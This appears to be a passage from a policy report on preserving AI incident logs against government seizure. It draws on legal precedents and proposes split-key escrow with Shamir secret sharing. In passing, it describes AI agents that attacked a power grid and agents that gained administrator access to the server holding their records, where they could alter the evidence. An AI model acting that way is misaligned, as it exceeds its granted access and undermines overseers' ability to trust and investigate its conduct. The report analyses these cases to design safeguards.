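In 2013, British officials instead demanded that the *Guardian* return or destroy its copies of Edward Snowden's NSA documents, and they threatened to go to court. The newspaper was publishing articles based on the documents, many of which concerned GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

The editor, Alan Rusbridger, told them that there were other copies in the United States and Brazil. He still agreed to destroy the set in London, because a British court could have stopped the paper from reporting on the documents and he did not want to hand over files that might help prosecutors build a case against Snowden. On July 20, *Guardian* staff destroyed the computers in the basement with angle grinders and drills while two GCHQ technicians watched.

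Officials reasonably worried that foreign spies could steal the files from a newspaper office, but destroying one set did not stop spies from stealing another. The *Guardian* kept reporting from New York and shared material with *The New York Times*. Prosecutors never charged its journalists. In 2015, a London museum displayed the remains of one of the destroyed computers.

Copies can still be seized from the people carrying them. On August 18, 2013, British police used a counterterrorism law to hold David Miranda at Heathrow Airport for nearly nine hours. He was carrying encrypted Snowden files for his partner, the journalist Glenn Greenwald, and the police seized his devices. In 2016 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had acted lawfully, but that the law lacked adequate safeguards for journalists.

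The *Guardian* had its other copies before officials gave it an ultimatum. Copying the files afterwards would have been much riskier, because a court might already have forbidden it. The grid company would have the same reason to send its logs elsewhere routinely, before anyone accused it of anything.

### Why investigators may need to take originals

A subpoena gives a company time to object, but a dishonest company can use that time to delete records. Perez-Lugones and Natanson had set their messages to disappear after a day, which was one reason Porter found probable cause for the search. An AI company whose agents had attacked the power grid could erase the most damaging transcripts within minutes of receiving a demand.

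Investigators can learn things from a machine that they cannot learn from a company's copy of its logs. A disk may contain deleted files, and someone who doubts an attestation may need to examine the chip that signed it.

AI incidents add another reason, because the AI itself may be able to alter the records. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to the server that held their message board before the company copied it. In such a case, even an honest company may be unable to guarantee that its records are intact, and leaving the machines running could let the agents change more of them. Officials might have to disconnect the equipment immediately to preserve evidence of what the AI did.

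These are good reasons for officials to take originals quickly, but they seldom require leaving the owner without a copy. Officers could copy the disks, compute the hashes in front of the company's staff, and leave a copy of everything that is safe to return. A judge could hold a sealed third copy in case either side disputed the others. Copying a data center full of logs might take days, so a warrant would need to specify which records to copy first.

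### The supply-chain label

Officials can also hurt a company without asking for its records. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a firm's products from defense contracts. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the department had never applied the label to an American company.

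The letters were dated March 3, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. It needed two because the department had used two different laws. According to a court brief by Anthropic (2026), it did not receive one of the written determinations, also dated March 3, until March 19. So it had to start contesting the label before it had all the official reasons.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one of the designations on March 26, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Lin found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She also found that the department had not shown the company's limits on military use might lead to sabotage. The government appealed on April 2.

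On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, declined to suspend the other designation, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They scheduled arguments for May 19. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reports that the Defense Department upheld the label in early June, before the court ruled. Anthropic complained that the government should have told it sooner.

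The military has a legitimate interest in choosing suppliers that let it use their products as it wants, and it could have bought another company's model. The label goes further because it can affect Anthropic's business with other defense contractors.

Nobody has reported that this dispute involved incident records, but officials could use the same power against a company that held them. A cloud provider or security firm with large federal contracts would risk losing them if it published logs that embarrassed the Defense Department. A custodian with no government business would be harder to threaten this way.

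### The June export controls

The Commerce Department's export-control office issued the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. A tip from Amazon about how a user could bypass the safeguards reportedly prompted the order, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026). Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

Very few people could check that evidence. Amazon presumably knew how the bypass worked, and Anthropic could test it on its own models after reading what it took to be the underlying report. Outside researchers did not have the report, and once Anthropic complied with the order, they had no working model to try the bypass on. The order removed the public's easiest way to find out whether the danger justified it.

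Officials had a serious argument for acting before any hearings. If the bypass had let foreign hackers use the models to find unknown software flaws, the hackers could have done a great deal of damage during a month of hearings. The controls also ended fairly quickly. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its filters, look for security risks and work with officials on procedures. Mythos 5 returned only for some American organizations. These terms do not show how dangerous the bypass was, because Anthropic had strong reasons to accept them even if it thought the officials were wrong.

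Officials sometimes got what they wanted without an order. Coleman reports that in June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The public got access on July 9. A company cannot appeal a request like this, and the June order against Anthropic had shown what officials could do if a company refused.

### Qwest's disputed claim

The government can also punish a company by not giving it work. In court papers that became public in October 2007, Joseph Nacchio, the former head of the phone company Qwest, said he had refused a request that the NSA made at a meeting on February 27, 2001, because he thought it was illegal. He claimed that the government punished Qwest for this and that the company lost government work worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

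Nacchio had a motive for saying this, because prosecutors had charged him with insider trading and he wanted to argue that he had expected secret contracts to improve Qwest's results when he sold his shares. The trial judge excluded the classified evidence, and in April 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 of 42 counts. An appeals court later agreed that the evidence would not have helped his defense. No court decided whether the NSA had retaliated.

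His story may be false, but a company that did lose contracts this way would have trouble proving it. Agencies choose between bidders for many reasons, and their reasons for choosing a supplier for secret work are also secret. Anthropic at least had a formal designation to challenge and a public dispute from which a judge could infer a motive.

### What helped some holders resist

Copies held elsewhere helped the *Guardian* more than any court did. It gave up its London files and kept publishing without having to persuade a British judge. Fulton County had no other full set of its records, so it depended on the government to make one.

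Fast access to a court protected Natanson's sources. Porter stopped officials from reading her files on the same day the *Post* asked him to. The government had already held her devices for a week by then, but the *Post*'s lawyers had persuaded it to delay a substantive review until January 20. Without that agreement, officials could have read many of the files before the case reached a judge.

The *Post* and Anthropic could act that quickly because they had the money to pay for lawyers. The *Post* had lawyers working on the problem on the morning of the search, and Anthropic could afford two lawsuits at once. Levison had appeared in court without a lawyer before he was fined for contempt. But money was not enough for Fulton County, which filed its request eight days after the search and lost.

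The effect of public support is harder to assess. It probably made it easier for the *Guardian* and Apple to refuse some demands. Publicity helped Anthropic directly, because Lin relied on evidence that the department was punishing the company for speaking to the press. A company that stayed quiet to keep officials friendly might have had a weaker case.

Anthropic had the same money and much the same public profile in June as in March, but in June it obeyed first. One likely reason is that violating export controls can be a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A custodian's willingness to fight one kind of pressure therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to another.

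The grid company could prepare for a search by having lawyers draft a request for copies, with a list of the logs it would need first. Even so, Fulton County waited up to two months for its copies. The company would be safer if someone else already had the logs, preferably a custodian that did not rely on federal contracts. A custodian abroad would be beyond the reach of an American search warrant, although officials could still threaten it with sanctions.

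## Custodians abroad and international bodies

An American search warrant doesn't let FBI agents enter a building in Geneva. Officials can still obtain records there by ordering someone in the United States to retrieve them or by asking the Swiss government for help. They can also use sanctions to cut the custodian off from banks and suppliers. The *Guardian*'s foreign copies of the Snowden files survived British pressure in 2013, but an AI company would have to choose its foreign custodian with these methods in mind.

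### Control matters more than location

In 2013 federal agents investigating a drug case obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. The emails were in a data center in Dublin, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. According to Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), a court held the company in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the law behind the warrant did not apply abroad. The government took the case to the Supreme Court.

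Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the justices ruled. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires communications and cloud providers to disclose customer records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the records are inside or outside the country. The government then got a new warrant for the same emails, and on April 17 the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) ended the case because the two sides had nothing left to dispute.

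*Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2019) notes that the Act does not define this phrase. In civil lawsuits, many American courts hold that a party controls a document if it has a legal right to obtain it. Some also count the practical ability to obtain it. An American AI company that rents storage in Ireland would control its logs under either test, so moving them there would not protect them from an American order.

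The Act may not cover a company's logs of its own tests, because those have no customer, but ordinary subpoenas can also reach documents abroad, including those of a foreign company with a US branch. In the early 1980s, prosecutors served a subpoena on the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. The bank said local secrecy laws restricted disclosure. A judge fined it $25,000 a day, for a total of $1.825 million, and an appeals court upheld the fine.

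The law firm Shearman notes that a provider can object that an order would make it break foreign law. But the CLOUD Act's formal procedure for this is available only if the customer is neither an American nor a US resident and the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as Britain does. In other cases, judges weigh the foreign law against American interests and often order disclosure anyway.

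An independent foreign custodian should therefore have no American parent, office or servers. It should also be careful about employing American citizens, because a federal court can subpoena documents from them even if they live abroad.

If the deposit agreement lets the AI company recall its logs, a court can order the company to do so. A judge might also order the company to sign a form consenting to their release. In *Doe v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a judge order a man under investigation to sign a form authorizing foreign banks to release his records. The agreement should therefore require the custodian to ignore any request from the company to delete the logs or give up the only copy.

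The company could safely keep a right to receive duplicates. Officials might use that right to obtain a set, but they could probably get the originals from the company anyway. The company needs to prevent an order that removes the last copy.

### The Boston College interviews

Even if a custodian has no American connections, its own government may have promised to help American investigators. Boston College faced the reverse situation when British police wanted records it held in the United States.

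From 2001, researchers on the college's Belfast Project interviewed former paramilitaries about the conflict in Northern Ireland. The project promised to restrict access to each interview until after the interviewee's death, according to Decisis' *Court upholds subpoena of confidential IRA interviews requested by UK criminal authorities*. Courthouse News reports that the contracts guaranteed confidentiality "to the extent that American law allows", although critics later said the forms the interviewees signed left out this qualification.

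British authorities were investigating the 1972 abduction and killing of Jean McConville, whom the Irish Republican Army suspected of being an informer. They used a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which two countries agree to gather evidence for each other. Letters Blogatory's *The First Circuit's Belfast Project Decision* (2012) describes how the Home Secretary sent a request to the US Attorney General, who asked a court to authorize subpoenas without first hearing from Boston College.

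The college received the subpoenas in May and August 2011, according to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. The college handed over its interviews with Brendan Hughes, a former IRA member who had died, but contested the demand for those with Dolours Price, who was still alive. A judge eventually ordered it to produce 85 interviews. In 2013 the First Circuit found most of them irrelevant but required the college to release 11, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP) reported.

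The college spent two years in court and kept most of its material, a better result than many American custodians have had against their own government. But it had promised its interviewees something it could not guarantee.

The United States has similar treaties with dozens of countries, including most of the ones where an AI company might want to keep its logs. The host government can usually refuse a request that it considers political or harmful to its essential interests, and the custodian may be able to challenge the request in a local court. The treaties exist to gather evidence, so they give officials no obvious way to have a copy destroyed. However, they often let the requesting country ask for secrecy, and a cooperative host might then forbid the custodian to discuss the request during the weeks when its logs matter most.

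### Swift's move to Switzerland

Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks. It used to store copies of the messages in both the Netherlands and the United States. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began issuing subpoenas for data from the copies in the United States. Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* explains that the Treasury could use this data only for counterterrorism.

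Three American newspapers revealed the program in June 2006. Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B International E-news, Issue 61* reports that Swift had not told any European data protection authority about the subpoenas, and that it later announced a new center in Switzerland. Swift told the European Parliament that it would also divide its network into two zones so that messages between European banks would stay in Europe.

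The move worked well enough to worry supporters of the American program. Agence Europe's *Moving SWIFT to Switzerland creates a problem* (2009) quotes Jean-Louis Bruguière, a former French antiterrorism judge, warning that it might seriously weaken the program. The United States could have argued that Swift, which had an American center, still controlled the European data, but it negotiated access with the EU instead. The European Parliament rejected an interim agreement in February 2010, but a revised one took effect that August. According to Swift (2011), the revised agreement had European authorities give the Treasury specific categories of data on strict conditions.

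Moving the data therefore gave Europeans a say in what the Treasury received, but they gave up much of that say because they also wanted to find terrorists. A foreign government might cooperate just as willingly after an apparent AI attack, especially if it feared the same system would attack the country's own power grid.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The US government can also disrupt a foreign custodian's work without asking for records. In February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which prosecutes war crimes and crimes against humanity. Trump's administration objected to the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis.

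Khan then lost access to his Microsoft email account. According to court staff, Microsoft had canceled the address and Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, Associated Press).

Microsoft disputes this. Its president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. That would still be true if Microsoft had disconnected only Khan. In February 2026, Microsoft executive Hugh Milward told British members of Parliament that the decision had been the court's, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When one member insisted that Microsoft had been obliged to cut Khan off, Milward gave an ambiguous answer. He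 said "We did", then repeated that the court can switch its own users on and off. Whoever disconnected Khan's account did so because of the sanctions.

*How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, published by the news site JusticeInfo, reports that the court's prosecutors also kept and managed evidence in software from companies based in Chicago and Boston. Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person can face up to 20 years in prison. Staff backed up the evidence because they feared that Microsoft would have to stop working with the court. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, software from a German state-owned company.

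The United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court on October 9, 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "cutting off their resources and crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). But the Treasury also issued licenses for some dealings with the court. One allows transactions needed to maintain the court's operations and lasts 180 days, until early April 2027. Another covers information technology. It has no end date, according to Sputnik's *ICC can continue working with US IT companies despite sanctions* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Dutch newspaper report. The court can therefore keep using American software for now, but only while the US government permits it.

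The court's European suppliers were also vulnerable to American pressure. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court weeks before the October sanctions, according to CNews' *America strikes at Europe* (2026). *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure* (Comiteau, 2026) describes a survey of 100 nonprofits in which at least 20 had ended or considerably reduced their cooperation with the court. A European company may have no legal duty to obey American sanctions but still need an American bank or customer.

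Three International Criminal Court judges have sued the US government for sanctioning them personally, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Such a lawsuit may eventually succeed, but a custodian needs to keep operating in the meantime.

An archive of AI logs would be easier to protect than a court with hundreds of employees. It could own its servers, use open-source software and keep enough money in local banks to pay its staff for a year or two. It would need to make these preparations before it became a target, because it could lose access to its only copy within hours if that copy were on an American cloud service. Sanctions would not necessarily stop Americans from reading what the archive published, because the law behind them generally bars the president from restricting the import of "information or informational materials".

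### Estonia's data embassy

Legal immunity protects some foreign custodians from the government of the country where they keep their records. Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg in what it calls a data embassy. The databases include its population and land registers, according to OECD OPSI, a body that studies innovation in government.

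Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement in June 2017. Its text appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the Luxembourg bill to approve it. Article 3 makes the premises "inviolable and thus exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution". Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter, except in an emergency such as a fire. Article 5 protects the equipment from every form of legal process, and Article 6 treats the stored data as Estonia's archives, which have the same protection as the premises.

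The agreement also covers the possibility that Estonia loses control of its territory. Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then give the archives only to an authorized Estonian representative, and if it can't identify one, it must protect them like its own. A treaty on AI records could include these terms almost word for word.

An AI company could not rent space in Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, because the agreement between the two countries covers only data that Estonia stores. Estonia would have to accept the company's logs and put them on its own equipment. Luxembourg could not then search for them, but Estonia could still read, delete or surrender them. Estonia depends on the United States for much of its defense, so it might not resist a serious request from Washington. The agreement also gives no immunity to individuals, which could leave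 the engineers who run the servers open to pressure.

### The archives of international organizations

The United Nations has broader protection under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. Section 4 makes the UN's archives, and "all documents belonging to it or held by it", inviolable wherever they are. The words "held by it" seem to cover records that others have deposited with the UN. Section 3 protects UN property from search, confiscation and other interference by any branch of government. The United States joined the convention in 1970, so these rules apply even at UN headquarters in New York.

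American law has a similar rule for other organizations. Under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, the "archives of international organizations shall be inviolable." But the Act applies only to organizations the president has designated, and he can withdraw any organization's privileges by executive order. An organization that relied on this law alone could lose its protection in the United States just when it needed it, so it should store its records outside the country.

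An international organization's immunity covers only its own copy of a record. In a 1980s case about the International Tin Council, Britain's highest court ruled that documents the council had properly passed to outsiders were no longer part of its protected archives. If an AI company sent the UN a copy of its incident records, the originals on the company's servers would be as exposed to legal compulsion and seizure as before.

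Inviolability also does not stop sanctions. The ICC's archives are inviolable under its agreement with the Netherlands, and nobody has reported that American officials searched them. The court's problems came from losing services and money. An organization can also waive its immunity, and the UN would be under great pressure to do so because the United States hosts it and is its largest funder.

### Which existing body could hold the logs

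No international organization currently has the job of keeping AI incident records. The table compares the most plausible candidates.

| Possible custodian | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A new UN evidence body | Treaty immunity, and the United States could not veto its creation in the General Assembly | Could take years to set up; depends on UN funding |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Immunity, and long experience with governments' confidential records | Its mandate is nuclear, and the United States has a seat on its board |
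| European Commission | Inviolable archives within the EU, and power to demand AI companies' documents | It can fine the companies whose logs it would hold |
| UK AI Security Institute | Staff who understand the logs | It belongs to the British government |
| Private foundation in a neutral country | Could start within months | No immunity; exposed to local courts and American sanctions |

The best model for a UN body is the one the General Assembly created in December 2016 to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. It has no court of its own. Its staff in Geneva preserve material from governments, charities and witnesses, and share it with prosecutors elsewhere. Russia could have vetoed such a body in the Security Council, but no country has a veto in the General Assembly, where 105 countries voted for it. The United States would oppose a similar body for AI, and it too could veto the body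 in the Security Council but not in the General Assembly.

From 2020 to 2022, the UN's intellectual property agency also ran a much simpler service that would suit commitments, selling dated certificates for digital files. Users sent only a hash, so the agency never saw the file. A revived version could give an AI company an official date for each hourly hash without receiving anything confidential, but it would not preserve the logs.

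The state-run AI security institutes are the only candidates with experience of reading agents' transcripts. Britain's institute discovered one of the 2026 incidents while testing an Anthropic model. But it is part of a government department, so ministers could order it to give up records or keep quiet. Britain also shares intelligence closely with the United States, and might not want to endanger that relationship to clear a foreign company. The equivalent American center is part of the Commerce Department, so it is not a useful custodian for a company accused by the executive branch.

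Institutes in Japan, Singapore, South Korea and elsewhere have their own reasons to avoid a confrontation with Washington. The international network of these institutes, which began in 2024, coordinates research and testing but is not an organization with protected archives.

A private foundation looks like the quickest practical choice. It could accept copies now and transfer a set to an international body if governments ever created one. The Commission has stronger legal powers, but a company would be reluctant to send all its logs voluntarily to a regulator that might find violations in them.

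### Who gets to examine flight recorders

Airlines and governments have long disputed who should hold the evidence after a crash. The rules on this are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, an aviation treaty administered by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation and normally takes custody of the flight recorders. Four other countries have a right to take part: those where the plane is registered, where the airline is based, where the plane was designed and where it was built. Each can appoint an accredited representative, who may examine the wreckage, attend the reading of the recorders and receive copies of relevant documents. A country whose citizens died can send an expert with more limited rights. If investigators lack the equipment to read a recorder, they should use another country's laboratory.

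These rights are far stronger than METR's were at OpenAI, because the company under suspicion does not set the terms. But ICAO has no police force to enforce them, and when a plane is shot down, the government that fired the missile may lead the investigation.

The worst example is the Soviet government's handling of the flight recorders from Korean Air Lines Flight 007. On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down the airliner after it strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people aboard. The Soviet government said the airliner had been spying. Soviet divers found the recorders within two months, but the government hid them and let its ships pretend to keep searching. In a secret memo, the defense minister and the head of the KGB advised against releasing the tapes because Western countries could use them to support their own account.

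President Boris Yeltsin revealed the secret in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and ICAO received the tapes in January 1993. Its investigators concluded that the crew had probably not known they were off course. For nine years, the accused government had held the only copy of recordings that contradicted its official story.

Iran was more open, but still slow, after its forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran on January 8, 2020, killing 176 people. It denied responsibility for three days. Ukraine, where the airline was based, and the United States, where the plane was built, had rights under Annex 13. But Iran kept the recorders for about six months before investigators read them in Paris in July. Its final report blamed human error by an air defense unit, and Ukraine and Canada rejected the report as inadequate.

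Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 shows how much better the system works when another country has custody. On December 25, 2024, the plane was damaged near Grozny in Russia, crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Kazakhstan led the investigation because the plane crashed there, and it sent the recorders to Brazil, where the plane's manufacturer is based. Investigators had the data in less than two weeks. In February 2025, Kazakhstan published a preliminary report that described damage from outside objects. President Putin acknowledged that October that Russian missiles had exploded near the plane.

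Azerbaijan was fortunate that Kazakhstan, which has close ties to Russia, chose an outside laboratory. The pilots' decision to cross the Caspian mattered even more, because Russia would have had first claim to the evidence if the plane had crashed near Grozny.

Rules modeled on Annex 13 would work poorly in the power-grid example. The attack happened in the United States, and an American company built and ran the accused system, so all the roles that give a country rights after a crash would belong to the U.S. government. An AI version of the rules would need to give rights to more countries, perhaps including those where the company had many customers or large data centers. It should also require a second copy of the logs to be made before any accident, because an AI company can send its logs anywhere, whereas a plane carries its recorders with it.

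### Legal limits on exporting logs

US export rules limit which logs an American company can send abroad. They can cover technical information as well as goods, and a transcript of a hacking test may contain a working attack or details of a controlled product. The rules make exceptions for sharing some information about software flaws and for responding to cyber incidents. But the incident-response exception is meant for people who fix the problem or coordinate the response, so an archive that only stores transcripts may not qualify.

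The company can avoid this problem in two ways. It can generally publish unclassified technical information without an export license, although publishing raw attack code would often be reckless. It can also encrypt the logs, because American export rules do not treat sending unclassified technology abroad as an export if the company uses strong enough end-to-end encryption and does not store the technology in Russia or certain other countries.

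Encryption only postpones the decision, because giving someone the key may count as an export. If the company keeps the key, the archive has a file it cannot read, and officials who take over the company get the key too. The company could divide the key among several holders, but it would still need advice on whether the exemption applies.

The government can also change the rules quickly. Its June 2026 order against Anthropic covered access to models, but officials might try a similar letter to stop a company from exporting logs. Such an order would not reach logs already abroad, which is another reason to send them routinely.

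The simplest arrangement under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would compromise the archive's independence. The archive would be a "processor", which handles personal data on the company's instructions and must return or delete the data at the end of the contract if the company asks. The company's power to demand the data back would let an American court reach the records through the company. To be independent, the archive would have to take legal responsibility for the data and justify keeping it, possibly against users who want their conversations deleted.

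Under Article 48 of the GDPR, European authorities may recognize a foreign order to disclose personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. An archive in the EU could therefore tell American officials to go through the archive's own government. However, an American court would not necessarily excuse a company in its jurisdiction from complying.

The Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosing messages between customers could apply to sending them to an independent archive. Companies could ask for consent in their contracts, but many business customers would refuse to let a third party store their confidential work. A company would do better to begin with logs of its own tests, because they contain less personal information and most of the known incidents of 2026 happened in tests.

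Trade secrets are easier to manage, since sharing one under a confidentiality agreement does not normally destroy its legal protection. But a leak would be hard to reverse. Raw reasoning transcripts could help a competitor train its own model, and system prompts may reveal how a company's safeguards work. An employee who sent such records to a foreign government without permission could also face prosecution for economic espionage, so senior managers would have to authorize the deposits.

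These limits favor sending encrypted logs of internal tests first, and customers' logs only where the contracts allow it. The grid company's deposited records would then have a gap, and officials could claim that the attack happened during a customer's job. The company could narrow the gap by also depositing a list of every job's start and end times, the machine it ran on and a hash of its full log. The list would contain far less private information than the logs and would show which ones were missing.

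### Whether people at home would believe a foreign custodian

Suppose a Swiss archive publishes the grid company's logs a week after the blackout. American officials could accuse the company of sending sensitive information to foreigners who were now interfering in a national emergency. Many people would find this persuasive, especially those who already distrusted the company.

A foreign custodian may have its own motives. After the Soviet Union shot down Flight 007, Japan and the United States had recordings of the fighter pilot's radio messages. The US government played them at the UN on September 6, 1983, forcing Moscow to abandon its denial and admit that day that its forces had brought down the plane. The recordings were genuine, but the first American transcript left out the pilot's report that he had fired his cannon, which Moscow said was a warning. The State Department corrected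 the transcript five days later. A foreign custodian could likewise publish a misleading selection from an authentic log.

The grid company's published hashes would remove part of this objection, because Americans could use them to check the foreign copy for altered or missing entries. The US federal rules of evidence let a qualified person compare hashes to certify that an electronic copy is authentic.

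Officials could still question whether the logs were complete and accurate to begin with, or say that the archive had delayed publication for political reasons. The archive could answer some of these complaints by setting the conditions for release in advance and applying them whether the logs incriminated the company or cleared it. A company might hesitate to accept those terms, but a custodian that released only favorable evidence would deserve little trust.

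The choice of country would matter too. Americans would have good reason to doubt an archive in China, whose government would benefit from a dispute between the US government and a leading American AI company. They might trust one in Britain or Canada more, but those governments would find it harder to resist American requests. Switzerland is a reasonable compromise, although it has a legal assistance treaty with the United States and its banks depend heavily on access to dollars.

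An American court, journalist or state attorney general that already had the same logs would be harder to dismiss as a foreign meddler. The grid company should therefore use the archive abroad to protect against losing the evidence, and try to have someone at home check it and present it to the public.

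## Splitting records among several custodians

A company could protect its logs from any one government by giving full copies to custodians in several countries, but any of those custodians could then leak the logs or surrender them under an order. To reduce that risk, the company can encrypt the logs and divide the key so that, for example, any two of five custodians can open a record together but none can open it alone.

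### How the escrow would work

The company in the power-grid example could run such an escrow automatically, starting long before the blackout:

1. Its logging program chains the entries by hash as it writes them. Every hour the company publishes the latest hash, and the custodians sign and date a copy.
2. The program encrypts that hour's log with a new random key, so opening one hour does not open any other.
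3. Five custodians each receive the encrypted file and sign a receipt for it.
4. The program splits the key into five shares with a threshold scheme and sends one to each custodian.
5. If a release condition applies, two custodians combine their shares, decrypt the log and compare it with the published hash.

The company keeps its own readable logs throughout, so it can still answer a subpoena and investigate its own agents.

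*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents and logging what they do, warns that someone with full control of a hash-chained log could rewrite all of it, and only a hash stored elsewhere would expose the change. Signing and dating records needs little new technology. *NovaFabric* (2026), for example, describes a system that seals the record of an agent's whole session with a signature and a trusted timestamp.

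Custodians cannot read what they store, so a dishonest company might deposit meaningless files or shares that do not fit together. Verifiable secret sharing lets custodians check that their shares are consistent without combining them. To check the files themselves, they would have to open some. If the company had faked 5% of the hourly files, opening 45 at random would give the custodians about a 90% chance of finding a fake.

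### Shamir's method

The standard threshold scheme, from Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), splits a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it, while *k* − 1 shares leave every possible secret equally likely. The 2-of-5 version works because two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

Suppose the secret is 7. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line q(x) = 7 + 3x. It works modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Custodians 1 to 5 receive q(1) to q(5), which are 10, 2, 5, 8 and 0.

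Custodians 2 and 4 can now recover the secret. Their points are (2, 2) and (4, 8), so the line rises by 6 over two steps and its slope is 3. Going back two steps from custodian 2's value gives the secret, 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Custodian 2 alone learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret from 0 to 10 has exactly one line that passes through (2, 2). For example, a secret of 0 fits a slope of 1, and a secret of 1 fits a slope of 6.

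To require three custodians, the company uses a random parabola instead of a line. To require *k* custodians, it picks a random polynomial q(x) = s + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹, where *s* is the secret. Any *k* points determine the polynomial. A real encryption key is a number of about 256 bits, so the company would replace the prime 11 with a much larger one. Each share is about as long as the key.

Shamir pointed out that the company can issue new shares of the same secret by drawing a new polynomial. Officials who obtained one share this year and another next year could not combine them, as long as the custodians had deleted the old shares. The company can also give an important custodian several shares. But in a 2-of-5 scheme, a court with two shares could open every record alone, and so could anyone who compelled the court.

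### How many custodians should have to agree

Suppose that a government manages to compel each of *n* custodians with probability *p*, independently of the others, and let X be the number it compels. It can read the record if X ≥ k. It can suppress the record if fewer than *k* custodians remain free, which means that X ≥ n − k + 1. The chance of compelling at least *m* custodians is

P(X ≥ m) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n.

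For example, officials must compel at least four custodians to suppress a 2-of-5 record. With p = 0.2, the probability of suppression is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 0.7%. The table gives the results for other arrangements, and for a case in which three of the five custodians are in one country that compels all three or none.

| Arrangement | Read, all independent | Suppressed, all independent | Read, three in one country | Suppressed, three in one country |
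|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 20% | 20% | – | – |
| Five full copies | 67% | 0.03% | 49% | 0.8% |
| 2-of-5 | 26% | 0.7% | 23% | 7% |
| 3-of-5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 20% | 20% |

These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured *p*, and it would differ between custodians and between reading the record and suppressing it. A custodian that surrenders its share under a subpoena can normally keep a copy, so officials who want the record gone need a more drastic order, though a temporary gag order would be easier to get.

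A low *k* suits a company that mainly fears suppression. Officials who take over the grid company can read its logs anyway, so keeping the custodians' shares from them protects very little. Five full copies would best protect against suppression, but any one custodian could then leak everything. The 2-of-5 scheme prevents that and keeps the chance of suppression below 1%.

Shamir recommended splits where n = 2k − 1, such as 3-of-5, to protect keys against both loss and theft. Such a split would make more sense for logs full of customers' private data.

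If every custodian's part is needed to decrypt a record, losing one part can make the record unreadable, even without an opponent. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members study these methods, divided the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three parts to decrypt the result. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee lost his part and the association had to void the election. According to NDTV, it will require only two of the three parts in future.

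A 3-of-5 scheme depends heavily on the custodians' independence. If three custodians are in one country, as in the columns for that case, the scheme is no better than a single holder, because one government controls enough shares both to open the record and to block it. A Chinese proposal, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), has a similar weakness. It would split the information that identifies an AI agent's owner between two state agencies, but acknowledges that a state which compels both can recover it. It also concedes that a threshold scheme resists abuse better.

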